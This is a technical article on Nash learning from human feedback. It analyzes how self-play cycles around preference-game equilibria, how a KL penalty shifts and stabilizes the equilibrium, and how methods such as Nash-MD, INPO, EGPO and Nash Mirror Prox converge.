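# KL-regularized Nash equilibria in preference games and their distance from the true equilibrium

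## Preference games and why self-play circles their equilibrium

To train language models on human preferences, developers have annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, then raise the probability of the kind of response that annotators choose. One family of methods treats this training as a game between two copies of the model and looks for the game's Nash equilibrium, which here is a way of responding that no rival beats more than half the time. The simplest training rules circle this equilibrium and never settle at it. Most methods in the family therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then settles, but at the equilibrium of a changed game. The distance between the two equilibria depends on the strength of the penalty and on the model it pulls toward.

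### The game and its equilibrium

A policy π, such as a language model, is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The theory treats each prompt separately, so we can omit the prompt and write π(y) for the probability of response y. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) builds the game from one quantity, the preference probability P(y ≻ y'), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y'. It is antisymmetric, meaning P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y), so P(y ≻ y) = ½. The win rate of one policy over another, P(π ≻ π'), is the average of P(y ≻ y') when y comes from π and y' from π'.

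In the preference game, one player picks a policy π and the other picks a policy π'. The first tries to maximize P(π ≻ π') and the second tries to maximize P(π' ≻ π), and these two values always sum to 1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists, and because the two players face the same problem, there is an equilibrium in which both use the same policy, π*.

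The equilibrium policy π* wins at least half the time against any policy. When both players use π*, each wins with probability P(π* ≻ π*), which is ½ by antisymmetry. Neither player can gain by switching, so P(π ≻ π*) ≤ ½ for every policy π, and therefore P(π* ≻ π) = 1 − P(π ≻ π*) ≥ ½.

For any other policy, one can ask how badly the best opponent would beat it. The answer, less one half, is the policy's exploitability:

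exploitability(π) = max over π' of P(π' ≻ π) − ½

An opponent's win rate against π is an average over the opponent's responses, so there is always a best opponent that gives the same response every time. Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Many papers instead report the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching policies. If both players use π, the duality gap is twice the exploitability.

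A second measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two policies:

KL(π, μ) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y))

The KL divergence between two policies is the average, under the first policy π, of the log-ratio of their probabilities, and it is zero only when the policies are equal. The order of the policies matters because the average is taken under the first. The reference policy, μ, is usually the model before preference training. A policy has full support if it gives positive probability to every response that μ can produce.

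A policy close to the equilibrium π* in KL divergence is hard to beat. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) bounds the duality gap by the KL divergence from the equilibrium, and for a single policy in a preference game the inequality becomes exploitability(π) ≤ √(KL(π*, π)/2). But a policy can also be hard to beat when it is far from π*. If people are almost indifferent, with every preference probability between 0.49 and 0.51, no policy has an exploitability above 0.01, whatever its distance from π*.

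### Why a single score is not enough

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a reward model instead of a game. It fits the model to give each response y a score r(y), usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption that P(y ≻ y') = 1/(1 + exp(r(y') − r(y))), and then trains the policy toward high scores. Under this assumption, most people prefer y to y' exactly when y has the higher score. Because scores are ordered, these preferences cannot form a cycle.

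The preferences of a group can form a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three types choosing among three responses. The first type prefers y2 to y1, the second prefers y1 to y3, the third prefers y3 to y2, and each type is indifferent on the other two pairs. If the types are equally common, y2 beats y1, y1 beats y3, and y3 beats y2, each with probability ⅔.

If the first type is slightly rarer than the others, with a share of ⅓ − ε, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores y1 slightly above the rest. The policy with the highest expected reward then always produces y1, even though y2 still beats y1 in nearly two comparisons out of three. If the first type is instead slightly more common, the same procedure always produces y2. The Nash equilibrium barely changes, giving y1 and y2 a probability of ⅓ + ε/2 each and y3 a probability of ⅓ − ε.

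### A game with three responses

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) compares training methods on a more lopsided cycle of three responses, a, b and c. Each entry gives the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

So b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c. Subtracting ½ from each winning probability gives margins of 0.4 for b over a, 0.4 for c over b, and 0.3 for a over c.

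To find the equilibrium, suppose that π* uses all three responses. Then each of them must win exactly half the time against π*. None can win more, or π* would be beatable; and since π* wins exactly half the time against itself on average, none can win less either. For response a this condition says that its gains against c balance its losses to b, or 0.3 π*(c) = 0.4 π*(b). For response b it says 0.4 π*(a) = 0.4 π*(c). The probabilities therefore stand in the ratio 4 : 3 : 4, and

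π* = (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) ≈ (0.364, 0.273, 0.364)

Each response gets a weight proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. Response b gets the smallest weight because the contest between a and c has the smallest margin. The same rule gives the equilibrium of the three-type population.

This equilibrium is the game's only one. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) state in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that every two-player constant-sum game has a unique equilibrium. That claim is too strong, because if people are indifferent between the two best responses, every mixture of them is an equilibrium.

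A policy that always produces b has an exploitability of 0.4, because an opponent who always produces c wins 90% of the time. Always producing c has a slightly lower exploitability of 0.3. The uniform policy is close to the equilibrium but not equal to it. Its exploitability is about 0.033, because c beats it with probability 0.533.

### One step of mirror descent

Self-play means that the current policy serves as its own opponent. The standard update for self-play is mirror descent, which in this form also goes by the name of multiplicative weights. From the current policy π_t it moves to the policy that does best against π_t, less a charge for changing too much in one step:

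π_{t+1} = the policy π that maximizes η P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π, π_t)

The step size η sets how much improvement the update buys per unit of change. The maximization has an exact solution:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t

Here Z_t is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each response's probability grows or shrinks according to how often that response beats the current policy.

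Liu and colleagues start at the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 0.3. Against this policy, a wins 39% of the time, b 46% and c 64%, so its exploitability is 0.14. The update multiplies the three probabilities by exp(0.117), exp(0.138) and exp(0.192) and rescales them, which gives roughly (0.193, 0.494, 0.313). Response c gains because it beats b, which the policy chooses half the time. As c becomes common, a starts to win more often. Once a is common, b starts to win more often, and the cycle repeats.

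Several published training methods for language models are versions of this update. Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains on pairs of responses without assuming a reward. Liu and colleagues show that exactly minimizing the IPO loss amounts to one step of mirror descent, so running IPO repeatedly on fresh samples is mirror descent up to sampling error. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) uses the same update but replaces Z_t with a constant.

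### Why the path is a loop

The circling has an exact explanation when the steps are very small. As η shrinks, the update turns into a smooth motion in which the logarithm of π_t(y) changes at the rate P(y ≻ π_t) − ½. Only the term −Σ_y π*(y) log π_t(y) in KL(π*, π_t) depends on time, and hence

d/dt KL(π*, π_t) = −Σ_y π*(y) [P(y ≻ π_t) − ½] = ½ − P(π* ≻ π_t)

If π* has full support, every response ties with it, by the balancing argument that gave the equilibrium of the three-response game. Every policy then ties with it too, so P(π* ≻ π_t) is always ½ and the right-hand side is zero. The KL divergence from the equilibrium therefore stays constant. With three responses, the policies at a given KL divergence from π* form a closed curve around it, and π_t moves around that curve. For the starting point above, the divergence is about 0.122.

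The constant also keeps the path away from the edges, where some response has probability zero. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) uses a conserved quantity of the same kind to derive a lower limit on every probability. In the three-response game, that argument gives a limit of about 1% for b and just under 4% for a and c.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that in any two-player zero-sum game with a full-support equilibrium, almost every learning path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Subtracting ½ from each payoff makes a preference game zero-sum, so the result applies to preference games that have such an equilibrium. It holds for a broad class of learning rules, so replacing the entropy-based update with another rule from that class does not stop the cycling.

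If no equilibrium has full support, the divergence can fall for a while. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the path then approaches the smallest set of responses that contains all the equilibria and keeps moving within it. The path can converge only when the game has a unique equilibrium that consists of a single response. This condition holds when one response beats every other. P(π* ≻ π_t) then stays above ½ until the policy produces the winner every time, so plain self-play finds the equilibrium. Bradley–Terry preferences with a single top score always have such a response. Self-play fails to converge when the preferences at the top form a cycle.

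Steps of finite size make matters worse. With a full-support equilibrium, the change in divergence over one update is

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) − KL(π*, π_t) = log Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η [P(y ≻ π_t) − ½])

The quantity in square brackets averages to zero under π_t, since a policy ties with itself. The exponential function is convex, so the average of the exponentials is at least 1 and the logarithm is at least 0. It equals 0 only if π_t is an equilibrium, so every step from any other policy moves it farther from the equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, established this lower bound for games with full-support equilibria and concluded that play drifts toward the boundary. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for players who learn from randomly sampled play, which is closer to how developers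 train a language model.

In the three-response game, each step raises the divergence only slightly, by about 0.0004 for the first, but the increases add up. Linearizing the update near the equilibrium shows that at η = 0.3 a lap takes about 100 steps and multiplies the divergence by about 1.5. A smaller fixed step size slows this drift but doesn't stop it. At η = 0.03, a lap takes about 1,000 steps and the divergence still grows by about 4% per lap.

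In simulations by Liu and colleagues, mirror descent with exact win rates moved away from the equilibrium and ended with a large duality gap. Repeated IPO and SPPO, which used only sampled comparisons, cycled in much the same way. Repeated direct preference optimization (DPO), which relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, swung between extreme policies, each of which produced a single response almost every time.

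### The average policy and the last one

Self-play does find the equilibrium in a weaker sense. Let π̄_T be the average of all policies up to time T. In the small-step limit, adding up the changes in log π_t(y) gives

log π_T(y) − log π_0(y) = T [P(y ≻ π̄_T) − ½]

because the average win rate against a series of policies is the win rate against their average. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so P(y ≻ π̄_T) − ½ is at most log(1/π_0(y))/T. From the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), no response wins more than 51.6% of the time against the average policy after 100 units of time, even though the current policy is still on its loop. With finite steps the guarantee is weaker. Munos and colleagues cite an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for a well-chosen step size.

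Game theorists call this average-iterate convergence. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that π_t itself approaches an equilibrium. The difference hardly matters for a game with three responses, because probability triples are easy to store and average. It matters a great deal for language models, because the theorem averages output distributions, and averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not in general produce that average. Drawing a response from π̄_T means picking one of the past models at random and generating the response with it, so all of them must be kept available. Liu and colleagues, who trained for up to 42 iterations in their language-model experiments, remark that this would require serving all the models at once and that to their knowledge nobody has done it. Wang and colleagues also object to the storage and inference this requires.

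Munos and colleagues tried a less computationally demanding substitute, Nash-EMA, which keeps a moving average of past parameters as a first-order approximation to the mixture of past policies. The convergence theorem for averages does not cover that approximation. In practice, developers release the final model or an earlier checkpoint, and if self-play is cycling, the quality of that model depends on where in the cycle it was saved.

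## What a KL penalty changes in the game

A KL penalty stops the cycling, but Munos and colleagues added it to the preference game for other reasons. In practice, a trained preference model supplies the probabilities P(y ≻ y'), and it may be accurate only on responses like those in its training data, which often come from the reference policy μ. Developers may also want the trained model to stay near a policy they know to be safe. Either concern is a reason to penalize a policy for moving away from μ.

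### Both players pay

The regularized preference between two policies is

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ)

When a player produces a response y, the penalty subtracts τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) from that player's payoff and adds it to the opponent's. This amount is positive if the policy π produces y more often than the reference μ does, and negative if π produces y less often, in which case the player gains. The average amount over responses drawn from π is τ KL(π, μ), which is never negative.

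The last term adds the opponent's KL penalty to the first player's payoff. It does not depend on π, so it does not affect the first player's choice. It is included so that P_τ(π ≻ π') and P_τ(π' ≻ π) still sum to 1 and P_τ(π ≻ π) is still ½. The value of the game therefore remains ½, and both players still face the same problem.

If the KL penalty applied to only one player, the players would generally end up with different policies, and training would have to maintain both. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that this is undesirable when each policy is a language model with billions of parameters. With symmetric penalties, one model can play both sides.

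### The fixed point

Against a fixed opponent π', a player wants the largest value of P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ). To find it, define a candidate policy

B(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for log μ(y) and substituting the result into the KL divergence gives

P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) = τ log Z − τ KL(π, B)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = B. So B is the one best reply to π'. At a symmetric equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself, and hence

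π_τ(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ) / Z_τ

The regularized equilibrium π_τ multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the response's win rate against π_τ. When τ is small, the factor is sensitive to small differences in win rate, while a large τ keeps the policy close to the reference μ. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write the same equation in logits, or unnormalized log-probabilities. A response's equilibrium logit is its reference logit plus 1/τ times its win rate.

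The formula resembles a step of mirror descent from μ with step size 1/τ, except that it uses win rates against π_τ, the policy where the step ends, instead of μ, where it starts.

With two responses, the equation can be solved by hand. Suppose the better response wins 90% of comparisons and μ gives each response probability ½. The two win rates against any mixture differ by 0.4, so the equilibrium odds in favor of the better response are exp(0.4/τ) to 1. At τ = 0.1, the odds are about 55 to 1, so the worse response has probability 1.8%, compared with zero in the true equilibrium.

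The same penalty has a much weaker effect in RLHF, where the optimal policy is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ), with a reward in place of the win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a 90% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of log 9, or about 2.2. At τ = 0.1, that gap multiplies the preferred response's odds under μ by more than three billion. Rewards can differ by any amount, while win rates can differ by at most 1, so a value of τ that suits one method is a poor guide for the other.

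A penalty can make reward maximization and the preference game lead to different responses even when a single score explains every preference. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, y1, y2 and y3, whose Bradley–Terry scores are 0, log 9 and log 2. Without a penalty, both methods always produce y2, which has the highest score. Suppose a strong penalty forces the policy to make y1 twice as likely as y2 but leaves the share of y3 free. Expected reward is then highest, at about 0.73, when the policy never produces y3, which scores only 0.69. But y3 beats that mixture of y1 and y2 with probability 50/99, so the solution to the preference game is to always produce y3.

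### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists knew this kind of equilibrium before anyone applied it to language models. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, studied players who compare expected payoffs with random error and assume that others do too. They defined a quantal response equilibrium as a fixed point of this process and fitted it to experimental data. In the logit version, the probability of a strategy is proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff divided by a noise level. If μ is uniform, π_τ is the logit equilibrium with noise level τ. The players in the regularized game make no errors, however. Each chooses a random policy because it maximizes expected payoff minus the penalty.

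McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the error goes to zero. Likewise, π_τ approaches a true equilibrium as τ shrinks if μ gives every response positive probability. The speed of convergence depends on the game and on μ.

Zhou and colleagues and Horwitz and colleagues use the name quantal response equilibrium for the KL-regularized equilibrium with any reference policy μ, which stretches the original idea a little. In McKelvey and Palfrey's *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games*, the key feature is that players choose better strategies more often than worse ones without always choosing the best. When μ is not uniform, better strategies are favored only relative to their probabilities under μ, so players may still choose a better strategy less often than a worse one.

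The three-response game shows the difference. Take μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the starting policy from the earlier simulation, and τ = 0.1. Solving the fixed-point equation numerically gives

π_τ ≈ (0.275, 0.280, 0.445)

Against π_τ, a wins 52.2% of the time, b 43.2% and c 52.9%. Response b is clearly the worst of the three, yet π_τ produces it slightly more often than a because the reference μ gives b much more weight. The changes from μ do follow the order of the win rates, with the share of c rising by 48%, the share of a rising by 37% and the share of b falling by 44%.

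Since c wins more than half the time against π_τ, this policy is not an equilibrium of the original game. It remains an equilibrium once the players pay. A policy that always produces c has a KL divergence of 1.20 from μ, compared with 0.10 for π_τ. The extra payment costs it 0.11, and its payoff falls from 0.529 to about 0.42. More generally, the equilibrium condition P_τ(π_τ ≻ π) ≥ ½ rearranges to

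P(π_τ ≻ π) ≥ ½ + τ [KL(π_τ, μ) − KL(π, μ)]

so π_τ wins at least half the time against every policy that is no farther from the reference than π_τ itself. Only policies farther from μ can beat it.

### Why the loop becomes a spiral

The penalty gives the game strong monotonicity, a property that pulls any two policies together at a rate set by their distance. To see this, let g_π(y) = P(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)), which is a response's win rate against π less the payment for producing it. Let A be the matrix of margins, with entries P(y ≻ y') − ½. For any two policies π and π' with full support,

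Σ_y [g_π(y) − g_π'(y)] [π(y) − π'(y)]

= (π − π')ᵀ A (π − π') − τ Σ_y [log π(y) − log π'(y)] [π(y) − π'(y)]

= 0 − τ [KL(π, π') + KL(π', π)]

≤ −τ ‖π − π'‖₁²

The first term vanishes because A is skew-symmetric. The margin of y over y' is the negative of the margin of y' over y, so the contributions cancel in pairs. The second term is the sum of the two KL divergences, written out. The last line uses Pinsker's inequality, which states that a KL divergence is at least half the square of ‖π − π'‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Munos and colleagues make the same argument for a pair of players, where four win rates that sum to 2 cancel another four that sum to 2, leaving only KL terms.

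An equilibrium exists by a minimax theorem, since each player's payoff is concave in that player's own policy. The inequality implies that it is unique. By the fixed-point formula, g_π(y) is the same for every response when π is an equilibrium. If π and π' were both equilibria, the first line of the proof would be a constant times a sum of differences that equals zero. The whole expression would then be zero, and by the last line this happens only if π = π'. The players also cannot use different policies in equilibrium, because in a symmetric constant-sum game each of those policies would form an equilibrium with itself, and only one policy does.

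The inequality also determines how the policy moves during self-play. In the limit of small steps, log π_t(y) now changes at the rate g_{π_t}(y), up to a term that is the same for all responses. The calculation that gave a constant KL divergence in the unpenalized game then gives

d/dt KL(π_τ, π_t) = −τ [KL(π_τ, π_t) + KL(π_t, π_τ)]

The right-hand side is negative until π_t reaches π_τ. The preferences still push the policy in a circle, but the penalty damps this motion, so the policy spirals inward to π_τ.

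All of this contraction comes from the KL penalty. The preferences contribute none of it, whether they form a cycle or have a clear winner, and the reference policy μ cancels out of the proof. How strongly the policy is drawn toward the equilibrium therefore depends on τ and not on μ, which affects where that equilibrium is.

The pull is weak when τ is small. In the three-response game, a lap takes about 30 units of time. Near the equilibrium, the penalty reduces the KL divergence by about 45% per lap at τ = 0.01 but by only 6% at τ = 0.001. Steps of finite size, however, increase the divergence by about 50% per lap at η = 0.3. At τ = 0.001 this increase outweighs the reduction, so the last policy converges only if the developer takes smaller steps. Convergence rates therefore depend on both τ and η.

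The cancellation depends on players caring only about average win rates. Horwitz and colleagues study players who also care about the spread and judge a response by a risk measure of its results against the opponent. The payoff is no longer linear in the opponent's policy, so a payoff term remains in the second line of the proof. The strong monotonicity constant they guarantee drops from τ to τ minus twice a number that measures the risk measure's distortion, so a weak penalty no longer guarantees contraction when the distortion is large.

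### What the penalty cannot remove or add

The factor exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ) is always positive and finite, so π_τ has the same support as the reference policy μ. No positive τ can therefore reproduce a true equilibrium that leaves out some response in that support. If the true equilibrium includes a response outside the support, π_τ gives that response zero probability however small τ is.

One can put numbers on both limits. Because π_τ ties with itself, KL(π_τ, μ) equals 1/(2τ) − log Z_τ, and since a KL divergence cannot be negative, log Z_τ is at most 1/(2τ). It follows that

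π_τ(y) ≥ μ(y) exp([P(y ≻ π_τ) − ½]/τ)

Even a response that loses every comparison keeps at least exp(−1/(2τ)) of its reference probability, which is about 1/150 at τ = 0.1. Because Z_τ is at least 1, no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

The upper limit matters for language models even though no response is strictly outside the support, since their output layer gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability. For example, if the reference produces an excellent answer once in a trillion attempts, the regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.1 produces it less than once in 45 million attempts.

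### Other penalties

These properties belong to KL(π, μ), the reverse KL divergence. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) allows other measures of distance from the reference, including the forward KL divergence, KL(μ, π), and the chi-square divergence, ½ Σ_y (π(y) − μ(y))²/μ(y). Setting the derivative of the penalized payoff equal across responses gives a different fixed point for each divergence. The last column of the table is for the earlier game with two responses, where μ is uniform and the better response wins 90% of the time.

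| Penalty | Equilibrium probability of y, where μ(y) > 0 | Share of the worse response at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ) / Z_τ | 1.8% |
| Forward KL | μ(y) τ / (τ + ½ − P(y ≻ π_τ)) | 11% |
| Chi-square | μ(y) max(0, P(y ≻ π_τ) − λ) / τ, where λ makes the total 1 | 0% |

Forward KL keeps more of the worse response because its weights fall as a reciprocal rather than exponentially. It also allows the policy to produce responses that μ cannot, if they win with probability ½ + τ against π_τ. No response can win more often than that, so the exploitability of this equilibrium is at most τ. The chi-square penalty can remove a response completely, and in this example its equilibrium is the true one.

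Forward KL pulls policies toward the reference more weakly than reverse KL does. In the monotonicity proof, it replaces the two KL divergences with Σ_y μ(y) (π(y) − π'(y))²/(π(y) π'(y)), whose terms are small for responses that both policies produce much more often than the reference does. Tang and colleagues therefore find that forward KL alone fails the condition in their convergence theorem, which requires a penalty at least as strongly convex as negative entropy. A weighted sum of forward and reverse KL can satisfy the condition because the reverse part supplies the missing convexity.

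Tang and colleagues describe forward KL as the only penalty in their experiments that fails this condition, but chi-square fails it too, because its slope stays finite near probability zero while the slope of the entropy grows without limit. The chi-square game is still strongly monotone with the same constant τ, so its equilibrium is unique. They derive uniqueness for all their penalties from the minimax theorem alone, which is not enough because the theorem also covers unpenalized games with many equilibria. The proof also needs the strict convexity of the penalty, which rules out a second equilibrium.

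## How training converges when the reference policy is fixed

With infinitely small steps, the KL penalty makes the policy spiral in to π_τ instead of looping. Real training takes finite steps, which can overshoot. The methods below all keep the reference policy μ fixed and differ mainly in how they limit the overshoot. The number of steps they are guaranteed to need to reach the same policy with the same accuracy ranges from a few dozen to several million.

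### One update, several opponents

Each step begins with a geometric mixture m_t of the current policy and the reference, which averages their log-probabilities:

log m_t(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log μ(y) + constant

The step then raises the probability of responses that do well against some opponent ν:

π_{t+1}(y) = m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ ν)) / Z_t

The choice of ν decides how fast training converges. To see why, take logarithms in the update and subtract ητ times the logarithm of the fixed-point equation for π_τ. Then average what remains over ν, average it over π_τ, and take the difference. The preferences contribute only η(ν − π_τ)ᵀA(ν − π_τ), which is zero because the matrix of margins A is skew-symmetric. The result is an exact formula for the new distance:

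KL(π_τ, π_{t+1}) = (1 − ητ) [KL(π_τ, π_t) − KL(ν, π_t)] − ητ KL(ν, π_τ) + KL(ν, π_{t+1})

Only the last term can increase the policy's distance from π_τ. It measures how far the opponent is from π_{t+1}, the policy that the step produces. If the opponent were π_{t+1}, this term would vanish and the step would multiply the distance by at most 1 − ητ, for any step size up to 1/τ. But π_{t+1} is not available until the step is complete, so a practical method has to use a substitute.

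### Nash-MD

The Nash-MD algorithm of Munos and colleagues uses the mixture m_t as the opponent. They prove that

KL(π_τ, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ, π_t) + 2η²

The formula above gives a short proof. The policies π_{t+1} and m_t differ only by the factor exp(η P(y ≻ m_t)) and a constant, and win rates differ by at most 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the average of an exponential, therefore shows that KL(m_t, π_{t+1}) is at most η²/8. The other terms that involve the opponent are never positive, so we can drop them. This replaces the theorem's 2η² with η²/8, so the published constant is 16 times larger than necessary.

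With a constant step size η, the inequality guarantees only that the divergence falls to about 2η/τ. The algorithm itself also leaves some error. If Nash-MD comes to rest, its mixture satisfies the fixed-point equation for a penalty of τ/(1 − ητ) instead of τ. At τ = 0.1 and η = 1, for example, the mixture is the equilibrium for a penalty of 0.111, and the policy is the best reply to that mixture. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, Nash-MD likewise leveled off at a positive duality gap in the regularized game.

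Munos and colleagues therefore let the step size shrink as η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)). By induction, the one-step inequality then gives

KL(π_τ, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1))

The same bound holds on average over many prompts. It guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and 8 million steps at τ = 0.01. With the smaller constant, 5,000 and 500,000 steps are enough, respectively.

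The early steps of this schedule are very large. At t = 0 the weight ητ is 1, so the mixture is the reference policy and the update moves the policy all the way to the best reply to μ. In the three-response game with μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and τ = 0.1, that reply is roughly (0.04, 0.21, 0.75). If training starts at μ, the divergence from π_τ rises from 0.10 to 0.37 in the first step. This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound after one step is 400.

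Nash-MD stores no past policies except the reference, which makes it attractive for language models. However, sampling from the mixture is difficult because its normalizing constant is a sum over all possible responses.

### Mirror descent on the regularized game

Ordinary mirror descent uses the current policy as the opponent. Its resting point is exactly π_τ, so the step size does not need to shrink. Liu and colleagues prove that if training starts at μ and η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), then after t steps

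KL(π_τ, π_t) ≤ (1 − ητ/2)^t KL(π_τ, μ)

Optimization theorists call this linear convergence because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line. At the largest step size allowed, the error bound shrinks by a factor of e in about 100 steps when τ = 0.1 and about 10,000 steps when τ = 0.01.

Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, list mirror descent among the methods whose last policy has no convergence guarantee, and attribute to it a rate of 1/T for the average policy. Liu and colleagues are right, as one can check by writing the update in another form. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022, moves to the policy π that maximizes

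P(π ≻ π_t) − τ KL(π, μ) − (1/γ) KL(π, π_t)

Here μ is the "magnet" and γ is the step size. Setting the derivative equal across responses gives the mirror-descent update again, with η = γ/(1 + γτ). Magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet is therefore mirror descent on the regularized game with an adjusted step size. Magnetic mirror descent keeps the regularization penalty exact, while mirror descent uses its linear approximation at π_t, but both produce the same policy when mirror descent's penalty for moving away from π_t is a KL divergence.

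Let a be the sum of absolute differences in probability between π_{t+1} and π_t, and let b be the same sum for π_{t+1} and π_τ. Averaging the logarithms over π_{t+1}, where the earlier calculation averaged over ν, gives

(1 + γτ) KL(π_τ, π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π_τ, π_t) + γab/2 − a²/2 − γτb²/2

The term γab/2 arises from playing the old policy instead of the new one. The two negative terms come from Pinsker's inequality and outweigh it whenever γ ≤ 4τ. Each step then multiplies the divergence by at most 1/(1 + γτ), which equals 1 − ητ. The step limit of Liu and colleagues corresponds to γ = 2τ, so their theorem is correct, but its limit is somewhat stricter than necessary. At γ = 4τ, the error bound shrinks by a factor of e in about 25 steps when τ = 0.1 and 2,500 steps when τ = 0.01.

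This argument also removes one reason for preferring Nash-MD. Munos and colleagues point out that MTPO, a method by Shani and colleagues (2024) for conversations with several turns, uses the mirror-descent update but has a guarantee that worsens with the inverse of the smallest positive probability under μ. Such a guarantee is useless for language models, because a response of 100 tokens that each have probability 0.1 has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and many responses are far less likely. Neither the Nash-MD bound nor the linear bound for mirror descent depends on this smallest probability. The initial error does not introduce the dependence either, since KL(π_τ, μ) is at most 1/(2τ) for every reference policy. In a game with one response per player, the dependence therefore comes from the proof and not from the update.

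### How INPO performs the update

Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, turns mirror descent into a training loss. In each round it samples pairs of responses from π_t and asks which response in each pair is better. It then looks for the policy π that minimizes the average of

[log(π(w)/π(l)) − (1 − ητ) log(π_t(w)/π_t(l)) − ητ log(μ(w)/μ(l)) − η/2]²

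where w is the winner and l is the loser. The middle terms are the log-ratio under the mixture m_t. Each comparison asks the new policy to raise this log-ratio by η/2 in favor of the winner. If two responses win equally often against each other, these demands cancel. Since each response meets opponents drawn from π_t, the least-squares solution changes its log-probability by η times its win rate against π_t, up to a constant. INPO therefore carries out the mirror-descent update without ever estimating a win rate separately.

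The published guarantee for INPO gives slower convergence than the one for mirror descent, with INPO's divergence shrinking in proportion to 1/(τ²T). It also assumes that every policy during training stays close to μ, which bounds the penalty part of the payoff, τ log(π_t(y)/μ(y)). Zhou and colleagues object that this assumption is unverified and not straightforward to verify.

However, the assumption always holds for exact updates that start at μ. The difference between the largest and smallest values of log(π_t(y)/μ(y)) across responses starts at zero. Each update multiplies this difference by 1 − ητ and then adds at most η, so it never exceeds 1/τ. The objection is stronger in practice, where sampling noise and incomplete minimization of the loss can take the policy beyond this limit.

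Incomplete minimization affects every method that defines the next policy as the solution of an inner minimization problem. Developers usually take only a few gradient steps on that problem, and the errors can accumulate from one round to the next. The theorems for Nash-MD and mirror descent assume exact win rates and exact updates, so they don't cover errors in estimating win rates or errors from incomplete minimization.

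### Playing against a trial policy

Extragradient methods come closer to the ideal opponent by taking each step twice. EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, first makes a mirror-descent step from π_t to a trial policy π'. It then returns to π_t and repeats the step with π' as the opponent:

log π'(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t) + constant

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η P(y ≻ π') + constant

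The trial policy is a forecast of π_{t+1}, and the two differ only because the win rates against π_t and π' differ. Zhou and colleagues adapted the scheme from the predictive update of Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), which maintains two separate players. One policy is enough here because the preference game is symmetric.

Each iteration of the exact method provably multiplies the upper bound on the divergence by 1 − ητ, if the step size η is at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With three responses and τ = 0.1, η can be at most about 0.14. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, so for language models the theorem covers only steps that are far too small to use.

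Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, proposed another two-step method, Nash Mirror Prox. Each half of an iteration solves the problem from magnetic mirror descent, with a pull toward μ and a second pull toward π_t. The first half uses π_t as the opponent and the second uses the result of the first. For τ ≤ ½ and γ ≤ 2, they prove that after K iterations

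KL(π_τ, π_K) ≤ (1 + γτ)^(−K) / (2τ)

The convergence guarantee for Nash Mirror Prox does not depend on the number of responses. Tiapkin and colleagues present this as an advantage over EGPO, whose guaranteed rate does. But when both methods compute their updates exactly, they are the same method, because the conversion η = γ/(1 + γτ) turns every Nash Mirror Prox iteration into an EGPO iteration. The better guarantee therefore applies to exact EGPO as well.

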